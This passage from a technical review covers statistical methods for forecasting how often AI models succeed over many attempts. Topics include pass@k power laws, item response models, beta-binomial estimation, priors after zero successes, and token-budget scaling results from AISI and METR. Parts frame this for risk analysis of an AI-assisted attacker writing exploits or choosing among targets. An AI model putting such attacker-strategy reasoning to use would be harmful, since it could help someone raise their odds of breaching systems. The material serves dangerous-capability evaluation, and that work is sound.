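This is a power law with exponent r = λ/a. (The exact constant also includes a factor of Γ(1 + r), which lies between 0.89 and 1 if r is below 1.) Ability appears only in the constant, so a better model starts with fewer unsolved tasks, but multiplying the number of attempts reduces the unsolved share by the same proportion for any model. With λ = 0.35 and a = 1, adding one logit of ability or multiplying the attempts by 2.7 cuts the unsolved share by 30%. With a = 2 and the same λ, the exponent drops to 0.175, and halving the unsolved share takes about 50 times as many attempts instead of seven times as many.

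If discriminations vary from task to task independently of difficulty, the tasks with the steepest curves determine the scaling at large k. A steep curve gives a task above the model's ability an extremely small p, so such tasks make up a growing share of those still unsolved as k increases. This makes the exponent hard to estimate reliably from fitted item parameters, because Dhar and colleagues found discriminations to be unstable.

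*DecompRL* (2026) reaches a similar result by measuring a problem's difficulty as ln(1/p), the logarithm of the average number of attempts needed to solve it. If ln(pass@k) follows the power law, difficulty on this scale follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is exponential. Gumbel distributions typically arise from taking the largest of many random quantities. The paper suggests that a problem may have several hidden dimensions of difficulty and be as hard as the worst of them. This would explain the exponential tail, but it is an interpretation, and the paper does not identify the dimensions.

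A normal distribution of difficulty does not give a true power law, because its upper tail thins out faster than any exponential, so the exponent keeps rising as k grows. Over a limited range, however, the curve can look much like a power law. In the table, a = 1 and difficulties have a standard deviation of 5 logits and a mean 5 logits above the model's ability. The table approximates the unsolved share by the share of tasks with p below 1/k.

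| k | Share of tasks with p below 1/k | Apparent exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | |
| 100 | 53% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 35% | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 9.6% | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.9% | 0.39 |

On a logarithmic plot, a straight line through the first two rows, extended to a million attempts, would predict that 17% of tasks remain unsolved, over four times the actual 3.9%. An evaluator with noisy data from two or three adjacent rows could easily make this error, because the bend in the curve is slight.

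### Attempts and training compute

The item response argument makes a prediction about models of different ability. If a single θ captures the difference between two models and all tasks have the same discrimination, then at large k pass@k depends on θ and k only through aθ + ln k. Plotted against ln k, the two models' curves should have the same shape and differ only by a sideways shift of a times the difference in ability. This holds for any distribution of difficulty. (If single-attempt success follows the complementary log-log curve, it is exact at every k.)

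Brown and colleagues also found that, for models from one family on one benchmark, the pass@k curves were roughly S-shaped, with similar slopes but different horizontal positions, and nearly coincided when shifted. Each model in the family therefore needed about the same multiple of attempts to get from one level of pass@k to another. The curves were compared only by eye, so this is loose support for the pattern.

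Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted a joint law to training compute and attempts. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and measured pass@k on HumanEval. Writing Q for pass@k and C for training compute, their formula is

ln(−ln Q) = ln A + α ln C + β ln k + δ ln C ln k,

with α, β and δ fitted to the data. They fitted it on smaller training runs with at most 32 attempts per problem, and its predictions for the remaining data were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. At a fixed training budget, the result is a power law in k. The last term lets its slope change with training, and the slope became steeper as compute grew.

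Normally distributed difficulties predict such a change, because a more able model starts further into the thinning tail, but a purely exponential tail with a single ability and equal discriminations does not. In the example above, 2.3 logits of extra ability have the same effect as ten times as many attempts, so they would raise the apparent exponent between 10 and 100 attempts from 0.13 to 0.18. Normally distributed difficulties would also bend each line slightly, which could be hard to notice over a short range of k. Training may also help with some tasks more than others, in which case no single θ describes its effect. Krajewski and colleagues leave open the connection with mixtures of item difficulties.

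*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) gives a solvable model of the simplest kind of fine-tuning, which adjusts only a network's last layer, on examples whose correct outputs vary by different amounts. The exponent in k is the smaller of two numbers, one that grows as training reduces the model's error and one set by the tail of intrinsic difficulty. At first, more training therefore makes extra attempts more productive. Once the exponent reaches the limit set by the tail, training only improves the constant, as in the exponential case. This suggests putting resources into training until that point and into attempts afterwards. Levi checked the predictions in simulations and in two experiments, one with people's varying labels for images and one with school mathematics problems, which is fairly thin support for applying the rule to large language models.

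*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) also found that the scaling law for training compute changes with k. Its formula includes a floor below which more compute cannot reduce −ln(pass@k). The fitted floor fell roughly exponentially with k and was near zero by about 100 attempts. An apparent limit on what training can achieve in single-attempt tests may therefore disappear when users can retry. Developers can divide one compute budget among model size, training data and the number of attempts, and *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes all three together.

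### Why an analyst should expect attempts to be dependent

A risk analyst usually cares about one task, such as breaking into a particular server, rather than a benchmark average. The spread of p still matters because the analyst does not know p for this task. They may know only θ and b, and the AI may do better or worse on the task than the curve predicts. It might have seen similar code in training, or it might consistently misread the server software's error messages.

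Repeated attempts at a task are like tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. The tosses are independent once the bias is known, but to someone who doesn't know it, a run of tails is evidence of a bias toward tails, which makes another tail more likely. In the same way, each failed attempt is evidence that p is lower than the curve suggests. Separate questions can violate local independence when they depend on a shared factor, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes, and two attempts at the same task share all such factors.

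When an analyst is uncertain about p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, their probability that all k attempts fail is the average of (1 − p)^k over the possible values of p. For k above 1, this average is larger than (1 − mean p)^k, so putting the mean p into the pass@k formula overstates the chance of success against a single target.

How much it overstates it depends on the spread. Consider three cases in which the mean of p is 0.01: every task has p = 0.01, p follows a moderately spread Beta(1, 99) distribution, or p follows a very uneven Beta(0.1, 9.9). In the last case, half of all tasks have p below about 1 in 16,000, while some 18% have p above 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues give the exact formula for a Beta distribution with parameters r and s:

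pass@k = 1 − Γ(r + s)Γ(s + k) / [Γ(s)Γ(r + s + k)].

| Attempts at one target | p = 0.01 for every task | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
| 1,000 | >99.9% | 91% | 37% |
| 10,000 | ≈100% | 99% | 50% |

The spread in task difficulty makes little difference over ten attempts. Over a thousand, success is nearly certain if p is exactly 0.01, but the chance is only about one in three if p follows a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution. Reaching a 50% chance of success takes 69 attempts in the first case and about 9,700 in the second.

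The same distribution shows how quickly the analyst should revise the estimate. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), the expected p after n failures is 0.1/(10 + n), so it falls from 1% to 0.5% after ten failures and to 0.1% after ninety. A success on the first attempt would instead raise it to 10%.

The last column's exponent of 0.1 is close to the 0.12 that Meir and colleagues estimated for SWE-bench Lite, but their estimate reflects differences in difficulty across a whole benchmark. An analyst with a good estimate of b already knows part of what makes the task hard, so the remaining spread should be narrower. The better θ and b predict p for individual tasks, the narrower it should be. Evaluators can check how well they predict p by running a model many times on each of several tasks with similar fitted difficulty.

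### One target or many

The spread of p matters much less to an attacker who can choose among many targets. Suppose the attacker makes one attempt at each of 100 targets, with p varying independently between them. From the analyst's point of view, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the analyst learns nothing about one target from a failure against another. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, under any of the three distributions.

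Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), a hundred attempts at a single target have only a 22% chance of producing at least one success. The expected number of successes is one whether the attempts are aimed at one target or spread across many, but a single target usually yields none, and when it yields any, the average is 4.6. This comparison assumes that the analyst knows the model's ability. If θ is uncertain, the chances of success against all the targets rise and fall together, much as they do for several steps of a fault tree that depend on the same model.

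Meir and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. One policy is to keep trying each problem until the model solves it, then move on. If the exponent r is below 1, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, because a few nearly impossible problems take up almost all the attempts. The number of problems solved then grows only as the total number of attempts raised to the power r, so with r = 0.12, doubling the attempts solves about 9% more problems.

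Their alternative, which they call Reset-and-Discard, gives every problem one attempt, discards the solved ones and starts another round with the rest. They prove that, for a large pool of problems with any distribution of difficulty, moving on after each attempt gives the highest expected number solved of any policy based on independent attempts. This is because, as described above, a problem the model has just failed has a lower expected p than one it hasn't tried. While untried problems remain, the number solved grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

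To test this, they replayed the SWE-bench Lite attempts that Brown and colleagues had recorded, leaving out 34 issues whose tests gave inconsistent results. Solving a tenth of the remaining 266 issues took 6,448 attempts when the agent stayed with each issue until it was solved, and 182 under Reset-and-Discard. Solving a quarter took 16,165 attempts the first way and 922 the second. Across all the levels they compared, Reset-and-Discard needed 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. Few users would keep trying an impossible issue indefinitely, so the reduction would be smaller compared with a policy that gives up after, say, twenty failures.

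Meir and colleagues prove that the advantage persists with an imperfect verifier, as long as the rates of false passes and false failures add up to less than 100%. The proof assumes independent attempts, so it does not cover an attacker who studies one server's responses and adapts. In preliminary experiments, Reset-and-Discard also solved more problems than a method that showed the model its previous wrong answer. Those were benchmark problems, where a hard one can be skipped without penalty, but an attacker who needs access to one particular server can't switch to an easier one.

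## Estimating success over many attempts from few samples

An evaluator can often run only tens of attempts at each task, whereas an attacker may make thousands. The test results alone give a fair estimate of pass@k when k is no larger than the number of attempts per task. For larger k, a forecast also depends on an assumption about how p varies between tasks, especially how many tasks have a very small p.

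### The unbiased estimator

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and m of them succeed. Putting the observed success rate m/n into the formula for pass@k gives an estimate that is too low on average when k is above 1. For example, if the true success rate is p = 0.01 and the model makes ten attempts, the evaluator has a 90% chance of seeing no success and would then forecast 0% for every k. If at least one attempt succeeds, the forecast for 100 attempts is close to 100%. The average forecast for 100 attempts is therefore about 10%, while the true figure is 63%.

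Evaluators avoid this bias with a formula that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on Codex, a code-writing model:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n recorded ones, are all failures. If the attempts are independent, its average over many repetitions of the test is exactly (1 − p)^k.

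If a model succeeds once in 100 attempts, its estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is k/100, or 10% for ten attempts and 50% for fifty. At k = 100 the estimate reaches 100%, because a selection of all 100 attempts must include the success. When k equals the number of attempts sampled, the estimate for a single task is always either 0% or 100%, so it is right only on average. Kazdan and colleagues derive a variance formula that, for a task with a 1% success rate per attempt and 100 sampled attempts, gives a standard error of 1 percentage point at k = 1 and 48 points at k = 100. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise.

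The formula works only up to k = n because it requires choosing k different attempts from the n sampled. No unbiased formula exists for larger k, since the expected value of anything computed from m is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while (1 − p)^k has degree k.

Adding tasks does not remove the limit, because n attempts per task reveal only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, as *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* proves. Using the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues recorded, the paper calculates which unsolved shares after 1,000 attempts would be compatible with shorter tests:

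| Model and benchmark | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range compatible with 16 attempts per task | Range compatible with 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests (competitive programming) | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

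The ranges in the last column assume an unlimited supply of similar tasks, so that the evaluator knows the distribution of success counts exactly. But with 128 tasks and 16 attempts at each, the paper's cruder interval, guaranteed at 95% confidence, typically runs from almost zero to 42% for the first row.

### Fitting a distribution to the counts

The most common way to forecast pass@k beyond n is to compute it for small k and extend a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues raise four objections. Ordinary regression assumes independent errors of equal size, but these errors are related, because all the points come from the same attempts, and they differ in size. Some benchmarks don't follow a power law, and those that do may follow it only at large k.

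The last problem can produce large errors. Suppose the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 0.95/k + 0.05/k^0.1. The first term dominates between one and ten attempts, and extending a straight line through those two points on log-log axes gives an unsolved share of 0.24% after 1,000 attempts. The true share is 2.6%, nearly all from the second term.

In their tests, some regression forecasts exceeded 100%. The regression they write down fits a line to ln(pass@k), and that line can rise above 0, where pass@k exceeds 100%. The power law of Brown and colleagues fits a line to the logarithm of −ln(pass@k) instead, so it can never exceed 100%, and this failure is not evidence against it.

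Kazdan and colleagues instead assume, as Levi did, that p follows a Beta distribution across tasks, with parameters r and s. The probability of m successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen task is then

C(n, m) B(r + m, s + n − m) / B(r, s),

where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). This is the beta-binomial distribution. They multiply these probabilities over all the tasks, find the r and s that make the product largest, and put them into the formula for pass@k under a Beta distribution. A task with no success in ten attempts then counts as evidence of a small p instead of as p = 0. An earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorted observed success rates into bins before fitting, consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

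They also change which tasks get the attempts. Each new attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the task with the fewest attempts. Until every task has one success, this is the same procedure as Reset-and-Discard. At large k, pass@k depends mainly on small values of p, so learning whether an easy task has p = 0.25 or 0.75 barely improves the forecast. For the simpler plug-in estimator, they calculate that the best number of attempts per task is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1). This peaks at p = 1/(2k), so when forecasting success over 1,000 attempts, the most testing should go to tasks that the model passes about once in 2,000 tries.

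Kazdan and colleagues ran their real-data tests on existing records of 10,000 attempts per problem on MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. They forecast pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000 from roughly 1 to 100 attempts per problem. Across the models and datasets, their forecasts were closer to the full records than those of the other methods, and for some models the mean squared error was more than ten times lower.

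In a simulation with 64 tasks and 256 attempts in total, the typical error at k = 1,000 was about 0.4 percentage points with equal sampling and 0.2 with adaptive sampling. The binning method was off by about 17 and 5 points, respectively. But the simulation drew p uniformly between 0 and 1, which is a Beta distribution, so the assumption of a Beta distribution was guaranteed to hold.

Adaptive sampling helps most when a benchmark has many easy tasks and a few very hard ones. It helps little when most tasks are hard, because equal sampling already uses most of the samples on them. On their real datasets, Kazdan and colleagues could not separate the effect of adaptive sampling from that of the beta-binomial fit. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities may see successes on only a few tasks, so adaptive sampling would probably help them less.

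Like the pass@k formula, the method assumes fresh, independent attempts, so it does not cover attackers who learn from their failures. The tests cannot check values of p much below 1 in 10,000, and developers may need forecasts for far more than 10,000 attempts.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* shows what happens when the Beta assumption fails. Fitted to the equivalent of 64 attempts per task, the beta-binomial predicted that 0.001% of GSM8K problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the records implied about 0.2%. One hard problem, with 13 successes in 10,000 attempts, caused the discrepancy. The model solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth curve fitted to those problems gives almost no probability to one this hard. In the other three cases, the forecasts overestimated the unsolved share by between 6% and 43% of its value. Even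 10,000 attempts leave some ambiguity. On CodeContests, 87 of 140 problems had no success at all, and the estimated unsolved share at k = 1,000 is 71% if their p is exactly zero and 68% if the evaluator allows for a small positive p.

A mixture of several Beta distributions can describe an outlier better. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fitted such mixtures to five or ten attempts per task and compared the results with records of 80 attempts. For pass@k averaged over every k from 1 to 60, mixtures fitted to ten attempts had a mean error of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the plug-in estimate. The paper recommends the unbiased estimator when the test includes at least k attempts per task, and the mixture only when it includes fewer. With 30 tasks and five attempts at each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, even for forecasts of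 only twelve times as many attempts as were tested.

### Borrowing difficulties from other models

A Beta distribution describes a benchmark as a whole but can't predict which tasks will be hard. Item response models can, if other models have already attempted the same tasks. Truong and colleagues use Beta-IRT, which treats a model's observed pass rate on a question as a score between 0 and 1 and assumes that these scores follow a Beta distribution around σ(a(θ − b)). The Beta distribution here describes deviations from that curve rather than differences between tasks. Once a and b have been estimated for each question from earlier models' results, only θ has to be estimated for a new model. The forecast for a benchmark is then the average of 1 − (1 − σ(a(θ − b)))^k over its questions.

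Truong and colleagues tested this on 12 language models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 attempts per question. The questions came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics contest, and from two multiple-choice exams. In each of 100 random splits, they estimated the question parameters from eight models, and the abilities of the other four from 50 attempts at each question. The forecasts of −ln(pass@k) had a smaller average error than plug-in estimates from the same 50 attempts for nearly every pair of model and benchmark. However, the plug-in estimate is fairly easy to beat because it is biased, and they did not compare their forecasts with the beta-binomial method.

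Truong and colleagues also estimated ability (θ) from the easier questions in a benchmark and used it to forecast the pass@k curve on the harder ones, with small errors. Abilities estimated from AIME 2024 also predicted results on AIME 2025, and the two sets of abilities had a correlation of 0.80. Correlations between the other benchmarks in this part of the study were weaker.

Before fitting, however, they removed questions with extremely low pass@1 because those questions do little to distinguish between models. This makes sense for measuring ability, but these questions determine success at large k. Suppose a benchmark has 90 questions with p = 0.1 and ten with p = 0.0001. After 1,000 attempts, a model should solve about 91% of them, and almost all the failures would be among the ten hard questions. Without those ten, the forecast would be nearly 100%. The "harder questions" in the transfer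 results are therefore only the harder ones among those that remained, and the study gives little evidence about tasks that a model passes once in several thousand attempts.

The savings also depend on extensive earlier testing. In a simulation, Beta-IRT recovered question difficulties from as few as two models, while using right-or-wrong answers required 64 or more. But each simulated pass rate had a standard error of only 1 percentage point, which takes 2,500 attempts at p = 0.5. With 50 attempts, the standard error would be about 7 points. Eight models were also too few to estimate discrimination reliably, so the main results use the Rasch form, with the same slope for every question. Truong and colleagues add that difficulties fitted under one test setup may not hold under another. A newly written exploit task may have no earlier results from which to estimate its difficulty.

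### Extrapolating from the most dangerous inputs

Someone trying to get a model to misbehave can vary the input instead of repeating it. Each input then has its own probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, which may depend mostly on a few unusually effective inputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the highest p among far more inputs than an evaluator can test. They measure p for each input in a test set, then extrapolate how the highest values rise as the number of inputs grows. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample.

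The forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many inputs as the test set. For misuse, with 900 test inputs and 90,000 later ones, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. Across all test set sizes, the method underestimated the worst input's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell-shaped distribution of scores. The forecasts assume that later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs and that users do not adapt to the model's replies.

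Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tested the method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* and found its forecasts less accurate. On real user prompts marked as toxic, its estimates were too low for all eleven language models they tried. They also show that the method can fail badly when later use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for such inputs.

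The method also needs a probability for each input, not just a pass or fail. For short replies, evaluators can sometimes calculate this directly from the model's output probabilities. For long agent runs, they would usually have to estimate it by repetition, which brings back the original problem of estimating from few samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probabilities of rare text outputs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, but this saving may not carry over to writing a working exploit, which is a different kind of rare event.

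### No success in 100 attempts

Suppose the exploit test had produced no successes in 100 attempts, rather than one success. The unbiased estimator would then be 0% for every k up to 100 and undefined for larger k. A model with p = 0.01 would fail all 100 attempts 37% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the model cannot write the exploit. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which 100 straight failures would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^100 = 0.05 gives p = 0.0295, or about 3%.

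If p were at that bound, another 100 attempts would have a 5% chance of all failing, so the bound allows anywhere from a 0% to a 95% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of success in k attempts is at most 10%, an evaluator needs about 28 times k failures in a row, because ln 0.05/ln 0.9 is 28.4. That is about 2,800 failures for k = 100 and 28,000 for k = 1,000.

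To get a single probability, an analyst has to start from a prior, a distribution for p reflecting their beliefs before the test. Two common defaults are the uniform prior, which spreads p evenly from 0 to 1, and the Jeffreys prior, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution with more weight near 0 and 1. The table also includes the uneven Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution from the earlier comparison of targets, and a prior that gives the task a 50% chance of being impossible for the model and otherwise spreads p evenly.

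| Prior for p | Expected p after 100 failures | Success in next 100 attempts | Next 1,000 | Next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.98% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 0.50% | 29% | 70% | 90% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.09% | 6% | 21% | 36% |
| 50% impossible, otherwise uniform | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

With a uniform prior, the chance that at least one of the next k attempts succeeds is k/(101 + k), which is 100/201 for k = 100. This prior puts a 99% chance on p being above 1% before the test begins, which few people would believe about a hard exploit, so it is less neutral than it may sound. The prior in the last row has the opposite weakness, because 100 failures raise its probability that the task is impossible from 50% to 99%. This happens mainly because the only alternative it allows is the same uniform prior, under which 100 failures are very unlikely.

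Zero successes in 100 attempts support the claim that p is probably below 3% for that model, task and setup, but they do not justify entering a probability of zero in a fault tree. Without other evidence about p, the analyst can infer little about whether the next 100 attempts would include a success, let alone the next 1,000. The evaluator should first confirm that the task is solvable and that the verifier accepts a correct solution, since a broken test would also produce zero successes.

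### How pooling helps and misleads

Results on other tasks can supply that evidence. An evaluator could run the model many times on tasks with similar fitted difficulty, fit a Beta distribution to the success counts, and update it with the 100 failures on the task of interest. If the fit gave Beta(0.1, 9.9), the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts would be 21%, compared with 91% under a uniform prior.

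Pooling tasks too strongly can hide the few that a model is able to solve. Suppose a model fails all 100 attempts at each of 20 exploit tasks. If p were the same for every task, the 2,000 failures would put the 95% upper bound on p at 0.15%. But if one task had p = 2% and the rest were impossible, the evaluator would still see no successes 13% of the time. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that one task would almost certainly succeed.

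An item response curve is a more cautious way to pool data because it allows for differences in difficulty, but it may have to be extrapolated a long way. For a task 9.2 logits above the model's ability, a curve with a = 1 gives p = 0.01% and a 10% chance of success in 1,000 attempts. With a = 0.8 the chance is 47%, and with a = 1.2 it is 1.6%. Slope errors of this size are quite plausible, given how unstable Dhar and colleagues found fitted discriminations to be. If no model has ever passed the task, the data alone also give no finite estimate of its difficulty, b, so the estimate depends on the analyst's choice of prior.

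Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that querying one model repeatedly reduces the noise in its results but does not add independent test-takers. They also pooled two public leaderboards for the same exam. The first recorded the probability a model gave to the correct option, and the second recorded whether its answer was right. The 22 models on both tended to get higher ability estimates from the second. Much of the difference seemed to come from what each leaderboard counted as a response, so an evaluator who combined such records without adjustment could mistake a change in scoring for a change in ability.

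## Longer attempts, more attempts and feedback

The forecasts so far assume that every attempt has the same token budget and that the user can tell which attempt worked. Outside a test, people can let one attempt run longer, start several independent attempts, or have the model submit one answer after another within a single attempt. Each choice changes the item response curve differently.

### Three ways to spend tokens

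A longer attempt changes ability. The simplest assumption is that multiplying the token budget by a given factor always adds the same amount:

θ(T) = θ₀ + γ ln(T/T₀).

Here θ₀ is the model's ability at the test's budget of T₀ tokens, and γ is the gain in ability from multiplying the budget by e. One attempt then succeeds with probability σ(a(θ(T) − b)), so a larger budget shifts the logistic curve to the left without changing its shape. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (UK AI Security Institute, March 2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. If these rates were for a single task, 25 times the tokens would add 2.1 logits, so aγ would be about 0.65.

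Independent attempts leave ability unchanged, and their effect on the curve follows from the pass@k formula, as worked out above.

When a model submits several answers within one attempt, its chance of success can change with each try, because it has its earlier answers in view and may know that they were wrong. Write h₁ for the chance that the first submission is right, h₂ for the chance that the second is right if the first was wrong, and so on. The chance of at least one right answer in k submissions is

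1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_k).

This equals pass@k if every h is the same. Useful feedback can make h rise from one submission to the next, but h is near zero after a few tries if the model keeps repeating the same wrong idea, so no single shift of the curve can describe both cases.

Original algebra combining the formulas for longer and for independent attempts shows when to split a budget. When success is unlikely, the success rate of one attempt grows roughly as T^(aγ). Splitting the budget into k equal attempts makes each about k^(−aγ) times as likely to succeed as one long attempt, so the overall chance of success changes by a factor of about k^(1−aγ). Ten short attempts succeed about 2.2 times as often as one long one when aγ = 0.65, but only about a third as often when aγ = 1.5. The two approaches break even at aγ = 1, where ten times the tokens and ten attempts both add 2.3 logits.

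That rule assumes a short attempt has some chance of success. Many tasks need a minimum amount of work, and even a thousand attempts would fail if each one fell short of it.

### How much larger budgets gained

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied all three uses of tokens. They tested six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. The five main benchmarks were TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software projects), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical conversations graded against physicians' criteria). They also included earlier AISI results, from a partly different set of models, on two cybersecurity benchmarks. One has 71 capture-the-flag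 tasks, in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden string. The other, "The Last Ones", is a single simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

On the main benchmarks, each model made ten attempts at every task, all with the same simple scaffold. When an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a second model ended the attempt if three or more submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. In half of the attempts, the model learned after each submission whether it was right, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. Either way, an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the best submission counted.

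The table compares success at the largest budget published tests usually allow with success at the study's limit. The gains are averages over the six models and over attempts with and without feedback.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 |
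| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 |

The two large gains are imprecise, with a spread of 11.0 points for FrontierMath and 10.4 for Humanity's Last Exam, and FrontierMath has only 12 tasks. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is tiny partly because the usual budget there is already 16 million tokens. AISI's later summary of this research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, all six models had stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, so another 10 million did almost nothing.

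On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI had found the same in its earlier work with Irregular, a security company, in which each organisation tested agents on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both far more than tests usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI warns that the samples were too small to estimate the true rates precisely.

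The average success rate across tasks can rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the budget even if success on each task follows an S-shaped logistic curve. If difficulties are spread evenly over a wide range, each extra unit of ability brings the same number of new tasks within reach, so the average rises almost linearly. AISI explains the smooth curves in a similar way. On its cyber tasks and on software tasks from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. An agent needs millions of tokens for an hour of human work and billions for a week's work, so each larger budget allows it to complete some longer tasks. The straight line must end when no harder tasks are left, so extending it to another set of tasks is risky.

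AISI says that METR's results suggest the gains at high token budgets may not hold for all software tasks. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, written from inside METR, reports that on RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine-learning research problems, progress within a single attempt typically levels off even on a logarithmic time scale, while more attempts keep helping. An agent on RE-Bench can usually see its score as it works, so a scaffold could run many short attempts and keep the best. The post adds that METR is still unsure of the limits of token scaling. On PostTrainBench, where agents have ten hours to improve a language model, some stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs were associated with better results.

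### Why a bigger budget is not the same shift for every model

In AISI's results, newer models gain more from a larger token budget, which is evidence against measuring γ once and applying it to later models. AISI estimates each model's 80% time horizon on its cyber tasks, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. If extra tokens added a fixed amount to every model's ability, every model's horizon would grow by the same factor, and horizons at both budgets would show the same rate of progress over time. Instead, the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

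McFadyen and colleagues split the improvement from older to newer models into three parts, using the five main benchmarks and the capture-the-flag tasks:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts.
- Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on tasks within reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes on those tasks.

Reach improved on all six benchmarks. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath and 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks, but by only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks and showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. It improved most on the capture-the-flag tasks, where the newest model needed about a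 quarter as many tokens as the oldest, or about 40% as many on the 27 tasks that every model could solve.

Reach and reliability both depend on p, so a single rise in θ would improve both. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5, for example, raises the chance of at least two successes in five attempts from 8% to 81%. A gain in efficiency is a different change, in which the model needs fewer tokens for the same p.

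A single θ doesn't fit every task, though. AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection. An analyst who gives a newer model a higher θ would forecast improvement on those tasks too.

### One deep run or ten shallow ones

McFadyen and colleagues reused the recorded attempts to compare how often one attempt succeeded within the full budget with how often at least one of ten independent attempts succeeded when each had a tenth of the budget.

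| Benchmark | One full-length attempt | Ten attempts with a tenth each | Total budget at which ten attempts pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | 23 to 30 million |

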